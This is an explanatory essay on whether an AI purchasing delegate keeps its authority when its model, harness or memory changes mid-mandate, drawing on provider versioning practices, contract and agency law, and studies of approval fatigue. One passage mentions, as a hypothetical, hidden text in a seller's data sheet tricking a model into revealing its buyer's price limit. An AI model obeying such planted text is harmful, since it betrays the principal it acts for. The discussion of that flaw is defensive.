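# When an AI delegate's model is updated partway through its mandate

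## What can change in an AI delegate while its mandate runs

An AI delegate is an AI system that a person or company authorizes to deal with others on their behalf, such as by negotiating a price, placing an order, or agreeing to terms. Some of these jobs take days or weeks, and the software can change before the job ends. Sometimes nobody on either side of the deal chose the change or even heard about it.

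Human agents rarely pose this problem. A buyer who opens a negotiation on Monday is the same person on Friday and, illness and bad memory aside, remembers what she offered. If she resigns, her employer knows, appoints someone else and can tell the seller. An AI delegate stays the same and remembers its offers only if somebody arranges for it to, and the people who make those arrangements are often not the people whose money is at stake.

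The *principal* is the person or organization the delegate acts for. The *counterparty* is whoever the delegate deals with, possibly another AI system. The *mandate* is the task, limits and duration of the authority the principal has given, and the *grant* is the record or credential that the principal uses to give that authority and others use to check it. The delegate has two parts, a model version and a harness. A *model version* is a single fixed set of trained weights (the numbers that determine how the model responds) released under an identifier. The *harness* is the software around the model, which consists of its instructions, its memory, its tools and the loop that runs them. A *provider* such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google trains and serves the model. An *operator* builds the delegate on top of the model, and may be the principal or a firm that sells the delegate as a service.

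A model keeps nothing from one request to the next. Each time, the harness sends the instructions and whatever history it has stored, and the model works from that text. This makes it easy to replace a model halfway through a negotiation by sending the next request, with the same transcript, to a different set of weights.

### The sensor purchase

Suppose a manufacturer authorizes a delegate to buy 1,000 sensors at up to $50 each within 30 days. On day 5 the delegate offers a seller $46 a sensor and says the offer is open until day 15. On day 8 a new model version replaces the old one. On day 10 the harness performs a *compaction*, which replaces the long working history with a summary so that the delegate can continue.

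After the model update on day 8, the manufacturer has something like a new employee with the complete file. After day 10, that employee has only a summary of the file. If the seller writes on day 12 to accept, the message reaches a model version that did not make the offer and is working from a summary that may not mention it. By then the delegate might have bought 1,000 sensors from somebody else.

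### How the model changes

An operator chooses a model by putting its name in each request. A *snapshot* name always points to one model version. An *alias* points to whichever version the provider currently chooses, so the provider can change the delegate's model without any action by the operator. Google moves each of its "latest" aliases whenever it releases a new version of that model, and promises two weeks' notice by email. OpenAI's `chat-latest` alias follows the model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *Changelog* lists moves on August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026. A 30-day mandate that began on a random day between the first and last of those dates had a slightly better than even chance of including a move. OpenAI recommends other models for production use, which would include purchasing.

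A model's name does not always show whether it is a fixed snapshot or an alias that can move to a newer one. Anthropic used to offer short undated aliases beside its dated snapshots, and in 2025 it typically moved them within a week of a new release, according to its *Models overview*. From the Claude 4.6 generation onward, the undated name is itself the snapshot. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing identifier, and says people commonly assume the opposite. OpenAI's reference page *GPT-6 Astra* describes snapshots as a way to lock in a version, but the only name under "snapshots and aliases" is the undated `gpt-6-astra`, so a customer cannot tell from that list which of the two it is.

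Locking in a model version, which developers call pinning, works until the provider retires that version. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, three for specialized variants and as little as two weeks for previews, and it reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. Its notice is sometimes shorter than six months. On October 14, 2026, it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on January 14, 2027. The minimum in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* is 60 days, which is what Claude Opus 4.5 is getting, with notice given on November 23, 2026 and retirement on January 22, 2027. Once either company has retired a model, requests to it fail. The delegate stops until the operator names another model, which is inconvenient but makes the problem obvious.

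Google often substitutes a successor instead. It made Gemini 3.7 Flash generally available on August 13, 2026. Eight weeks later, on October 8, it announced that requests for 3.7 Flash now went automatically to 3.8 Flash. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces Google's announcements, has no earlier entry about the switch. Google is giving 14 days' notice for Gemini 4 Argon, which it released on October 13. In an entry dated December 1, it announced that all requests for Argon will go to Gemini 4 Carbon from December 15. Google said that existing integrations will keep working, but warned that Carbon may use more reasoning tokens on complex tasks, which can make it slower and more expensive to run.

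For a delegate with an open offer, a smooth substitution is arguably worse than a failure, because nothing breaks that would give anyone a reason to check. Even two services from the same company can handle the same model name differently. Google's cloud platform for businesses typically returns an error for a retired model. Its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed Gemini 3.7 Flash as supported on November 16, more than five weeks after Google's other service began redirecting requests for it.

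Given these periods, an operator who starts the 30-day sensor mandate with an ordinary OpenAI or Anthropic snapshot that has no retirement date yet will finish before any retirement takes effect, barring safety exceptions. With a preview model or a "latest" alias, notice could come on day 2 and the switch on day 16. A version change on day 8 of such a short mandate is therefore partly a result of the operator's choice of model. Operators can't avoid version changes this way when a standing mandate runs for years.

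That calculation assumes that the operator buys directly from the provider, but many buy through an intermediary with its own schedule. GitHub (2026) set September 1, 2026 as the date for dropping Claude Opus 4.5 from its Copilot coding assistant, well before Anthropic had announced a retirement date for the model. Anthropic's date is more than four months after GitHub's. Retell AI (2026), a platform on which companies build voice agents, scheduled an automatic migration for May 25, 2026, to move agents from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.6 and from two Gemini Flash models to Gemini 3 Flash. Sometimes the customer finds out afterwards. In *does vercel actually have gemini-3-pro access, or is it counterfeit?*, James, a user of the hosting company Vercel, noticed odd benchmark results and asked on the company's forum whether it was secretly sending Gemini 3 Pro requests to another model. Vercel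 replied that it had rerouted them to Gemini 3.1 Pro so that customers' apps would not go down.

A *router* can also change the model for a single request. Anthropic runs classifiers, which are smaller automated systems that screen for dangerous content, on every request to its Fable 5 model. When a classifier flags a request, Anthropic sends it to Opus 5, which has less biological capability. This fallback applies mainly to offensive hacking techniques and much of dual-use biology, and Anthropic intends it to be visible to the user. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that users of its chat product can manage the automatic switching. When software calls the model directly, a flagged request comes back as a refusal unless the developer has set up a retry on another model. If Anthropic's servers perform the retry, they mark the response to show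 it.

OpenAI has varied in how it tells users about rerouting. When it began rerouting some users of its Codex coding tool over cybersecurity checks, it planned to notify them but had not yet added the notices, according to a statement quoted by a participant in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*. For some later models, OpenAI tells the user that a request needs extra checks and offers a retry on a faster, possibly less capable model. A negotiation over sensors will rarely trigger a classifier for malware or virology. But routing can switch a delegate to another version and back within an afternoon, so "the version that holds the mandate" may not refer to a single version.

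### How everything around the model changes

The harness can change while the model stays the same. In September 2026 OpenAI opened a public beta of its Agents API, in which OpenAI manages the harness, including the compaction of history and recovery from failures. The provider therefore makes decisions that operators used to make, though operators still control other parts of the setup. Since October 30, OpenAI has let them replace the whole list of tools in a running session, and some of the replacements take effect at the next call to the model. On December 3 Google added a preview feature, also recorded by Releasebot, that lets operators send new system instructions mid-conversation. An operator could use it on day 9 to lower the sensor limit from $50 to $45, and the seller would not see the change.

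Google also sells a ready-made agent, Antigravity, which an operator can call by name, leaving the choice of model to Google. On September 17 Google released a new version with different built-in tools, including one that edits selected lines of a file instead of rewriting the whole file. It scheduled the old version to shut down on October 5, 18 days later. On November 12 it made Gemini 4 Hydrogen the agent's default model.

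A delegate can change even if its operator pins the model and leaves the harness alone. Anthropic warns that its request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic (the step that picks each next word from the model's probabilities) can change under a fixed identifier, though it expects the visible differences to be minor. Such differences are not always minor. On September 25 OpenAI fixed a bug in image encoding that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It kept both models' names and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. A delegate that read a seller's scanned data sheet on September 24 might have read it differently two days later.

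Finally, the delegate can lose its history. A *context reset* is any event after which the delegate no longer has its earlier conversation in context. One form is compaction, which replaces earlier conversation with a summary. In the Agents API, compaction now runs in the background by default, though operators can make the session wait for it. Whether the summary preserves a promise is harder to determine than whether a reset happened. Another form is a sliding window, which drops the oldest material as new material comes in. Google introduced one for its live voice service in April 2025, along with session state stored for up to 24 hours. Stored history can also expire. On a discounted tier for work that can wait, Google keeps the state of an interaction for seven days. If the sensor delegate relied on that store alone, its exchange of day 5 would be gone on day 12, three days before the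 offer lapsed. Operators of Google's Memory Bank, which stores facts for agents between sessions, can also edit or delete individual memories manually.

If a provider gives notice of these changes, it notifies its customer, who is usually the operator. OpenAI and Anthropic email customers who are actively using a model that is about to retire, but Anthropic tells those who reach its models through a cloud platform to check the dates themselves and not rely on an email. The manufacturer hears about the change if the operator passes it on. No one notifies the seller, who has a $46 offer and may be turning away other buyers because of it.

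### Two questions

The seller's acceptance on day 12 raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the new version keeps the authority to bargain and buy at up to $50 a sensor without fresh approval from the manufacturer. The second is whether the seller can still accept the $46 offer until day 15.

Whether a delegate can make new offers is a separate question from whether its earlier offers still stand. If a company dismisses a human buyer on day 8, the buyer's authority ends, but the seller still has the letter the buyer posted on day 5. Conversely, a new version with full authority to buy might try to withdraw the $46 offer because $43 now looks achievable, but its authority to make new offers does not settle whether it can withdraw an old one.

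On whether the authority carries over there are three positions:

- Authority belongs to the relationship: the manufacturer engaged a purchasing service, and whichever version currently runs that service holds the authority.
- Authority belongs to a particular agent, the one the manufacturer had reason to trust on day 1, and it ends when another takes that agent's place.
- Authority survives the kinds of change that the manufacturer approved in advance, and no others.

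## First position: authority belongs to the relationship and survives updates

On the first position, the delegate kept its authority when its model was updated on day 8. The manufacturer signed up for a purchasing service, gave it an account and set its limits. The manufacturer never chose a set of weights and may not know which company trained them. So the new version automatically takes over the grant and keeps it until the 30 days run out or the manufacturer withdraws it.

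This is probably also what most principals would assume if nobody raised the subject. A purchasing manager would be surprised to learn on day 12 that the delegate had lacked authority since day 8 because a provider had pointed an alias to a new model. The manufacturer may have no contract with that provider.

### The law of automated contracts

The law on electronic contracts mostly fits this view. In the United States the main text is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute that 49 of the 50 states have adopted, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. It covers any "electronic agent", meaning a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or answer a message without human review. Under section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person if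 it was that person's act, which, according to the official comment, includes the acts of the person's software. In one of the comment's examples, which is close to the sensor purchase, a company programs its computer to order goods when inventory data falls within certain parameters, and the computer issues a purchase order in the company's name. The order is attributable to the company, just as if an authorized employee had typed it.

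Section 14 allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing. According to the comment, the intention to contract comes from the "programing and use" of the machine, so nobody has to intend that particular contract.

These rules assume that an electronic agent is a tool with no will of its own, so the person who uses it is responsible for the results. Taken literally, this means the question of whether authority passes to a new version hardly arises. A carpenter who replaces a saw halfway through a job does not have to authorize the new saw. Likewise, the manufacturer is still the one buying sensors on day 12, but with different equipment.

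The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws had fairly rigid programs in mind in 1999. In its comment, it also anticipated software that learns from experience and rewrites its own instructions, and it left courts to interpret "electronic agent" accordingly. But ordinary ordering programs received updates then too, and the rules on attribution and contract formation do not depend on which release sent the order.

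The more recent text is the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in July 2024 and published with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL 2025). A model law has no force until a state enacts it. Article 7 gives priority to any attribution procedure the parties have agreed on. Otherwise, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and that person cannot escape attribution merely because the outcome was unexpected. To identify the person, the guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controls how it operates, who benefits, what the contract is for, and what is customary between the parties. The person does not have to know about each action the system takes. In the sensor case, that person is almost certainly the manufacturer, both before and after day 8.

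UNCITRAL's earlier texts assumed that the contracting parties, or people working for them, programmed or operated the software. The 2024 law assumes that third parties may run the software and that the contracting parties have limited control over its programming, but it still attributes the software's actions to the user. A provider replacing a model is a good example of that limited control, so this rule is about as close as the law comes to the day 8 problem.

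Under article 8, which states may include or leave out, the seller cannot rely on an action if the manufacturer could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the manufacturer did not expect it. The guide describes an unexpected action as one where the party would have refused the contract or accepted it only on fundamentally different terms. If the new version offers $500 for a sensor that the seller was discussing at $46 the week before, the manufacturer has a decent argument. If the offer is $50, the manufacturer has no argument because it named that figure itself.

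The model's version could be relevant as evidence. Under the guide, information about a system's design and operation may be relevant to what its user should have expected, so a notice that the model was about to change might matter. It would probably hurt the manufacturer, who would find it harder to claim surprise after being warned that behavior may change. The parties can also agree to make the version matter. UNCITRAL leaves them free to specify a particular system or software product, so the manufacturer and the seller could agree that only offers from a named snapshot count, though few buyers and sellers of sensors will have thought of this.

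All this supports the first position more firmly for the seller than for the manufacturer. Attribution establishes whose offer the seller received, but not whether the manufacturer should regard the new version as having its permission. The guide states that attribution connects an output with a person rather than with the machine, and that the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, still applies. How that law will adapt is unclear, and *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) describes the treatment of AI agents that learn or modify themselves as uncertain. The two statutes show that commerce can run on rules that ignore the version, but this doesn't mean a principal who cares about the version is confused. Whether the seller can hold the manufacturer to a particular offer also depends on separate rules about withdrawal and mistake.

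### A firm whose staff change

Defenders of the first position can also point to how people deal with firms. A company that hires an accounting firm makes its agreement with the firm. If the accountant who prepared the March figures leaves in April, a colleague takes over the work, and nobody asks the client to sign a new engagement letter. A client who wants a particular partner can name her in the contract. Most don't, because they trust the firm to send someone competent.

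The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, takes a similar view of responsibility. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) says businesses are responsible for an AI agent as they would be for an employee, even if another company designed or supplies it. A business therefore can't blame its supplier's new model when a customer complains. However, the guidance is about responsibility to consumers, which is a narrower question than who has authority to act.

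The comparison with a firm makes some AI services look more careful than they are. An accounting firm chooses the replacement accountant, supervises her work, and risks its own reputation if she is bad at the job. Usually some colleagues who know the client stay on. When a provider replaces a model, it is as if everyone at the firm left on the same night and an outside agency picked their successors. An operator does roughly what the firm does if it tests the new version before switching and monitors it afterwards, but not if it uses a "latest" alias and only skims the email announcing the switch two weeks ahead. The CMA expects businesses to test AI agents before deploying them and to check their performance regularly, so even a regulator that likes the employee analogy does not treat continuity of service as sufficient.

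### Why not ask the principal each time?

The first practical argument is that flaws need quick repair. Suppose someone discovers that text hidden in a seller's data sheet can trick a model into revealing its buyer's price limit. The provider should fix this within hours. If every change ended the grant of authority, the operator would have to either run the flawed version or halt every negotiation until each principal replied, which could take days over a weekend. The CMA tells businesses to act quickly when an agent's behavior may break consumer law, for example by refining its prompts or workflows, and warns that delay may itself lead to a breach. Prompts and workflows are part of the harness, so requiring fresh approval for harness changes would also delay repairs.

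This position also protects the seller, who cannot see what happened on day 8. If the delegate's authority lapsed then, the seller would bear the risk of an event that only the other side could discover. A cautious seller would start asking for confirmation with every message, which would remove much of the benefit of using a delegate. Some credential designs already treat the delegate as a stable party. For example, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent one lasting identifier and draws the language model outside the agent.

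The argument with the most data behind it is that people stop reading approval requests when they receive too many. Anthropic's engineers call this approval fatigue, also known as consent fatigue, in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which traditionally asked its user before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are presumably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show that users have stopped reading. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session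 and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

Anthropic published these numbers to explain why it was replacing most such requests with an automated check. The testers were not working on their own projects, which might have made them more careless than usual. Other studies found similar patterns. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. They approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while the number of comments they wrote per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same repositories fell over the period. All four of the main AI agents in the study received updates during 2025, so some of the extra approvals may reflect better code. In a study of 16 people in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), three read permission requests carefully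 and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make the requests go away. Repeated approval may come from habit or the need to keep working rather than from growing trust, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) concludes about software practitioners.

This carries over only partly to model updates. The coding users faced dozens of requests in a session, while a manufacturer with one delegate would see perhaps one per mandate, even on an alias that switches models as often as OpenAI's `chat-latest`. Fatigue is a serious problem for a rule that requires approval of every change to the tools, instructions and safety filters, or for a company that has one person approving updates for 200 delegates. It's a weaker objection to asking about the occasional replacement of the whole model.

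A detail in the Anthropic data supports this distinction. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but 3% of the individual permission requests. People can evaluate a plan, but a notice that one model name has replaced another gives the purchasing manager almost nothing to evaluate. He would probably approve it even if it were the only request he saw all month.

### The version the manufacturer never saw

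The main objection to the first position is that the manufacturer's trust may have been based on how the old version performed. Perhaps the manufacturer watched it place 20 small orders and turn down bad prices before giving it $50,000 to spend. Those orders are weaker evidence about a successor than about the model version and harness that placed them. The objection still applies if the delegate is called a tool, because people also test tools before trusting them with expensive work.

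Defenders reply that the manufacturer relied on an *effect ceiling* as well as good behavior. An effect ceiling is the outer limit a principal sets on what a delegate can do under a grant. As long as software outside the model enforces that ceiling, no version can buy more than 1,000 sensors, pay more than $50 for any of them, or continue after day 30. The worst case is a bill for $50,000, which the manufacturer accepted on day 1. If the manufacturer becomes uneasy, it can revoke the grant. People seem willing to set limits when software makes this easy. In the *Options, Not Clicks* study, participants granted permissions with specific boundaries 3.5 times as often when they used a tool designed for the purpose.

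This is a good reply to fears of disaster, but it does much less about mediocre work. Suppose the old version would have closed the deal at $46, and the new one always pays $50. The manufacturer loses $4,000 by spending $50,000 instead of $46,000, and no limit stops the purchase because it is within all of them.

The manufacturer could lower the ceiling to $46, but then the delegate would have to turn down a seller whose best price is $48, which the manufacturer would have been happy to pay. Each dollar off the ceiling cuts the possible overpayment by $1,000 but also rules out some acceptable deals. The manufacturer gave its delegate room to bargain because it didn't know what a good price would be. Below the ceiling, the outcome depends on how the current version bargains, which the manufacturer has not seen.

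Research on coding agents has found related problems with limits. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* had seen agents do more than they asked while staying within the permissions they had given. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports that Michael and Roesner examined 21 proposed designs and five commercial agents and found that a permission set in advance may not suit a later situation. Neither result concerns model updates, and the overpaying buyer does less than the manufacturer hoped, whereas the coding agents did more than they were asked. But in all these cases, the permission specifies which actions are allowed and omits most of what would make them good ones.

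The right to revoke helps only if the manufacturer notices the problem in time. The operator may be the only one told of an update, if anyone is, and a single invoice at $50 looks normal because the market price may have risen. By the time someone asks, the delegate has bought the sensors and the mandate is over. Revocation is more useful under a standing mandate. If the delegate buys 1,000 sensors every month, three invoices in a row at exactly the maximum price might prompt a question, but by then the manufacturer has overpaid by $12,000.

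A defender can accept all of this and still say that it concerns quality, not authority. When a law firm sends a weaker negotiator, the client is still bound by the deal she makes and takes its complaint to the firm. That seems right as far as the seller is concerned, but the manufacturer then needs someone to complain to. UNCITRAL preserves any claim a user may have against the company that supplies the system but does not create one. The manufacturer therefore depends on its contract with the operator, which the operator has kept if it promised only that the delegate would stay under $50.

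## Second position: authority is given to a particular agent and ends with it

The manufacturer that paid $50 a sensor may object to more than the quality of the negotiating. It gave the delegate $50,000 to spend because it had watched one model version place 20 small orders and turn down bad prices. On day 8 a different model took over the bargaining. According to the second position, the delegate's authority ended then because the manufacturer never chose the new model, even if that model would have negotiated just as well.

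The best support for this position comes from the law on human agents, which doesn't strictly apply to software. Under section 1.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of American law, agency requires one person to agree to act for another. A model version is not a person, and the statutes on electronic contracts treat it as a tool. But judges have been deciding for centuries what should happen when a principal trusts one person and gets another, and their reasoning may also apply to model updates.

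### The rule against passing authority on

An agent generally may not delegate a job that rests on personal trust or calls for judgment. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this rule strictly in *Warner v. Martin* (1850). Martin & Franklin, tobacco manufacturers in Richmond, Virginia, sent tobacco to Charles Esenwein, their selling agent in New York. In August 1841 Esenwein ran short of money and sailed for Europe, leaving his clerk, Engelbert Caprano, in charge. Caprano let John Warner, one of Esenwein's creditors, take about 250 boxes of the tobacco against Esenwein's debt to him. The business failed on September 3.

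The Court held that the manufacturers could recover the value of the tobacco, even from a Philadelphia firm that had honestly bought some of it from Warner. It reasoned that Warner knew Esenwein was in trouble and that handing over goods to settle an old debt is not a sale. It also held that Caprano could not have transferred the tobacco in any case, because Esenwein was the agent and Caprano was only his clerk. A principal hires an agent for his skill and integrity, so the agent has "no right to turn his principal over to another of whom he knows nothing".

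Something similar happened to the manufacturer on day 8. It knew the record of one model version and nothing about the next. Esenwein picked his own stand-in, whereas the provider or the operator chose the new model version and the old one had no part in the choice. But the Court's reason concerns what the principal knows about the substitute, so it applies no matter who arranged the substitution.

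The rule has exceptions. California Civil Code section 2349 lets an agent delegate in four cases "and in no others": when the act is purely mechanical, when only the sub-agent can lawfully do it, when local custom allows it, and when the principal has specially authorized it. The second mostly covers things like hiring a lawyer to appear in court. The other three could matter to the sensor delegate.

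The Illinois Supreme Court explained the exception for mechanical acts in *Eldridge v. Holway* (1857). Edward Eldridge, who lived in New York, gave Zenas Cobb the power to recover a building lot in Chicago. Cobb had a lawyer deliver the written demand to the occupant. The trial court excluded evidence of the demand, holding that Cobb could not delegate, and the Supreme Court reversed. It reasoned that delivering a notice takes no skill or judgment, and that the rule against delegation matters only where the principal might be "neglected or injured by substitution".

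Placing an order at a fixed price looks mechanical in this sense. If the seller accepts $46 and nothing remains except to send the purchase order, any version of the model would send the same one, as would a clerk. Before that, though, deciding whether to raise the offer from $46 to $47 or wait a week to see if the seller gives way takes judgment, and up to $4,000 depends on it. The manufacturer probably delegated the purchase largely to get that judgment.

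On this view, an update need not cancel the whole mandate. An operator could let the new version complete purchases that are already agreed, but stop it from bargaining until the manufacturer approves the new version. The two tasks are hard to separate in practice, since even a routine order may require someone to notice that the delivery date has slipped or that the data sheet describes a different sensor.

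Custom is probably the operator's best exception, because providers replace models constantly and people in the software business know it. The Court in *Warner* gave custom some weight. An agent could use a broker where that was the usual course of business, and owners who had long accepted a sub-agent's work were bound by it. But the Court refused to accept any custom of leaving the job to a clerk. A manufacturer that has used AI delegates through a dozen updates without objecting has arguably accepted the practice, unless it has never heard of model versions.

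If the operator's terms reserve the right to change models, the manufacturer has probably agreed to substitution, even if no one there read the clause. So the rule against substitutes is mostly a default that an operator can remove with one line in its terms. California's phrase "specially authorized" leaves some room to argue that a general clause is not enough.

### If the operator is the agent

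Suppose the manufacturer hired a firm to run the delegate. The firm is a legal person and can be an agent, which makes the model version something like a subagent. Under section 3.15 of the Restatement, a subagent is a person whom an agent appoints to do work the agent has agreed to do for the principal. The agent needs authority to make the appointment and is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct.

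The operator clearly had authority to use the first version, because it was selling an AI delegate. Whether it had authority to use the next one depends on the contract. Either way, the manufacturer now has someone to complain to, which the first position did not guarantee. The manufacturer would still have to show that the delegate bargained badly, and a single invoice at $50 is not enough evidence of that.

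An operator without authority to substitute might also lose its fee. isurv's *John McCann & Co v Pow* summarizes an English case from the 1970s in which the owner of a flat hired McCann to sell it. McCann sent the details to a second firm of estate agents, and the buyer learned of the flat from that firm. The buyer told the owner that he had come privately, so the owner assumed that no commission was due. The Court of Appeal rejected McCann's claim for commission. It held that an estate agent's work requires personal skill, so McCann had no implied authority to appoint a subagent. It also rejected McCann's argument that the second firm's role was merely ministerial, meaning that it required no discretion. An operator might therefore need authority to delegate even work that seems mechanical, like collecting quotes.

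Competent work by a substitute may not earn the fee either. Stuart Pilbrow telephoned a law firm in southern England and asked for a solicitor. The receptionist put him through to Miss Lee-Haswell, who handled most of the firm's family cases but was not a solicitor. He lost his case, felt that the firm had handled it badly, and refused to pay the remaining bill of just over £1,800. He learned that she was not a solicitor only at about the time the firm sued him. In *Pearless De Rougemont & Co v Pilbrow* (1999), the England and Wales Court of Appeal accepted that her work met the standard of a competent solicitor and that a solicitor would probably have done no better for him. It still awarded the firm nothing, because the firm had promised legal services by a solicitor and, the Court held, had not performed that contract at all.

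Suppose the operator's order form lists several models, and the manufacturer picks a named snapshot. If the operator runs a different one without saying so, it is in the same position as the law firm, even if it buys the sensors at $46. The Vercel customer who asked for Gemini 3 Pro and got Gemini 3.1 Pro has a similar complaint, although the substitute was presumably the better model.

*Pearless* supports the second position less than it first appears to. Pilbrow asked for a solicitor, and any solicitor would have done. The firm's mistake was to send someone who was not a solicitor. It could presumably have replaced one solicitor with another halfway through his case. A manufacturer that asks for "a model that has passed our negotiation test" has made the same kind of request, and a new version that passes the test would satisfy it.

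### Is a replaced model dead?

Under section 3.07 of the Restatement, an individual agent's death ends the agent's actual authority, whether or not anyone knows of the death. An individual principal's death ends it only once the agent has notice. Under New Hampshire's statute on powers of attorney, an agent's authority also ends when the agent becomes incapacitated or resigns. The statute protects people who deal with the agent in good faith without knowing that the authority has ended, and under the Restatement, an agent's apparent authority can likewise outlast actual authority.

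When a provider points an alias to a new model, the old version is usually still running, often for other customers, and the operator could switch back the same afternoon. So if a model version is the agent, its removal on day 8 is usually more like an employer moving a buyer to another account than like a death.

Retiring a model is closer to the death of an agent. For agents that are not individuals, such as companies, section 3.07 ends authority when the agent ceases to exist or "commences a process that will lead to cessation of existence". Applied literally to models, this rule would end authority too early. Every delegate running on Claude Opus 4.5 would have lost its authority when Anthropic gave notice in November, although the model had two months of service left. Clients of a company that is winding up have reason to worry, because it may have creditors to satisfy and staff who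 are leaving, but a model works the same after notice of its retirement as it did before.

Section 3.09 fits the problem better because nobody has to decide whether the old agent is dead. Under it, authority ends when the agent should reasonably conclude from the circumstances that the principal would no longer agree to the agent's acting. If the operator tests the new version before day 8 and finds that it always pays the maximum, the operator should conclude that the manufacturer would object. If the tests find no difference, the authority probably continues. That seems sensible, but it gives up the strict form of the second position, because a change of version no longer ends authority by itself.

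### Substantial interests and key people

Under a related rule in contract law, someone who has promised to do something can usually have somebody else do it. Section 318 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts makes an exception where the other side has a "substantial interest" in having a particular person perform or control the work. The Uniform Commercial Code applies the same test to sales of goods.

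The US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit applied that test in *Sally Beauty Company, Inc. v. Nexxus Products Company, Inc.* (1986). Nexxus, which made hair products, had given a company called Best the exclusive right to distribute them in most of Texas. Sally Beauty then bought and absorbed Best. Nexxus, which competed with Sally Beauty's parent company, Alberto-Culver, cancelled the contract. Sally Beauty wanted a trial to prove that it could distribute the products as impartially as Best had. The majority held that no trial was necessary because Nexxus had bargained for Best's efforts, and the law could not force it to accept the risk that Alberto-Culver would someday interfere.

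The sensor case would closely parallel the Seventh Circuit case if the operator switched the delegate to a model owned by a sensor maker's parent company. The manufacturer would have a substantial interest in refusing, and it shouldn't have to wait for evidence that the new model favors the parent's sensors. The usual update, from one version to the next by the same provider, introduces no such conflict, so the manufacturer would have to show that it was relying on that particular version. Its 20 trial orders would help, but the operator could reply that they tested the service. The court treated reliance on a particular person as a question of fact, and refused to assume it merely because the two companies' executives had spent several days together before signing.

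Judge Richard Posner dissented. The same people were apparently still distributing the products, except for Best's president, who had quit, and Posner thought a court should ask whether the change was likely to impair the work. If Nexxus was worried, it could have demanded assurances from Sally Beauty before cancelling. The same procedure would be reasonable for a model update. The manufacturer could ask the operator to show that the new version bargains as well as the old one, and withdraw the authority if the operator could not.

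Posner also observed that if Best's president had resigned without any merger, Nexxus could not have cancelled, because the contract did not depend on his staying. Parties who want a contract to depend on a particular person can add a key-person clause. Investors in private funds often add one, so that if a named manager leaves, the fund stops making new investments until the investors approve a replacement.

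A key-person clause for the sensor delegate might name a model snapshot and suspend new offers whenever the delegate runs on anything else. Some proposed protocols would enforce a similar rule automatically by voiding the delegate's credential when its model changes. A key-person clause is the most workable form of the second position, because the manufacturer chooses it knowingly and the delegate's work pauses instead of ending. But people need such clauses only because a contract with a firm otherwise usually survives a change of staff.

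### What would have to be the agent

All these arguments assume that the model version corresponds to the person in the human cases. If it instead corresponds to something like the accountant's education or her mood that week, then nobody replaced the agent on day 8. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025), which proposes ways to measure whether an AI agent stays the same over time, makes identity depend on the level at which one picks out the agent. Philosophers have proposed several levels, though mostly to work out where an AI's mind would be if it had one.

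The weights are the simplest candidate for the agent, because they are fixed and a change of weights is a definite event. But *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports several objections to treating the model as the individual, including that the same model behaves very differently in different contexts. Suppose also that the seller uses a delegate too, and both delegates run on GPT-6 Astra. If the weights were the agent, then, absurdly, one agent would be representing both sides of the sale. Under section 8.03 of the Restatement, an agent must not deal with its principal on behalf of an adverse party, so every such negotiation would be a breach of duty unless both principals consented. Nobody thinks of the two delegates as one agent, because they have different instructions and different histories.

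Beckmann and Butlin prefer what they call the virtual instance, meaning one model as it runs in one conversation. As a model reads, it computes and stores numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word), and it uses these to produce later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized model, the prediction made at the 101st token uses 64,000 links to earlier positions. These links carry much more than the transcript does, so Beckmann and Butlin think they could hold something like a mind together over a conversation. A new model can't take over the old one's links and has to compute its own from the transcript, so on this account the delegate of day 5 ended on day 8.

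Jonathan Birch thinks there is too little connection between one step of a model's processing and the next for anything to persist. Beckmann and Butlin reject this view. If Birch is right, there is no continuing agent for the second position to apply to, even when the delegate's model is never updated.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues for a third candidate, the thread, which is held together by the memory of a conversation. A thread can pass from one model to another as long as the next model takes over the context. On this view, the delegate survives the update on day 8 because the new version receives the complete transcript. It is at greater risk on day 10, when compaction leaves only a summary. A manufacturer that accepted this account and wanted its grant to end with the agent would therefore pay more attention to memory than to model updates.

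Many developers build delegates as if the harness were what mattered. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes Ada, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Software outside the model supplies everything that makes the agent Ada, including a specification with 11 values, a fixed identity sentence added to every request, and memories from earlier sessions. The paper calls this design model-agnostic because a developer could supply the same material to another model. Doing so would preserve Ada's name, written values, and memories, but not necessarily its ability to judge a seller's bluff, which depends heavily on the model's weights.

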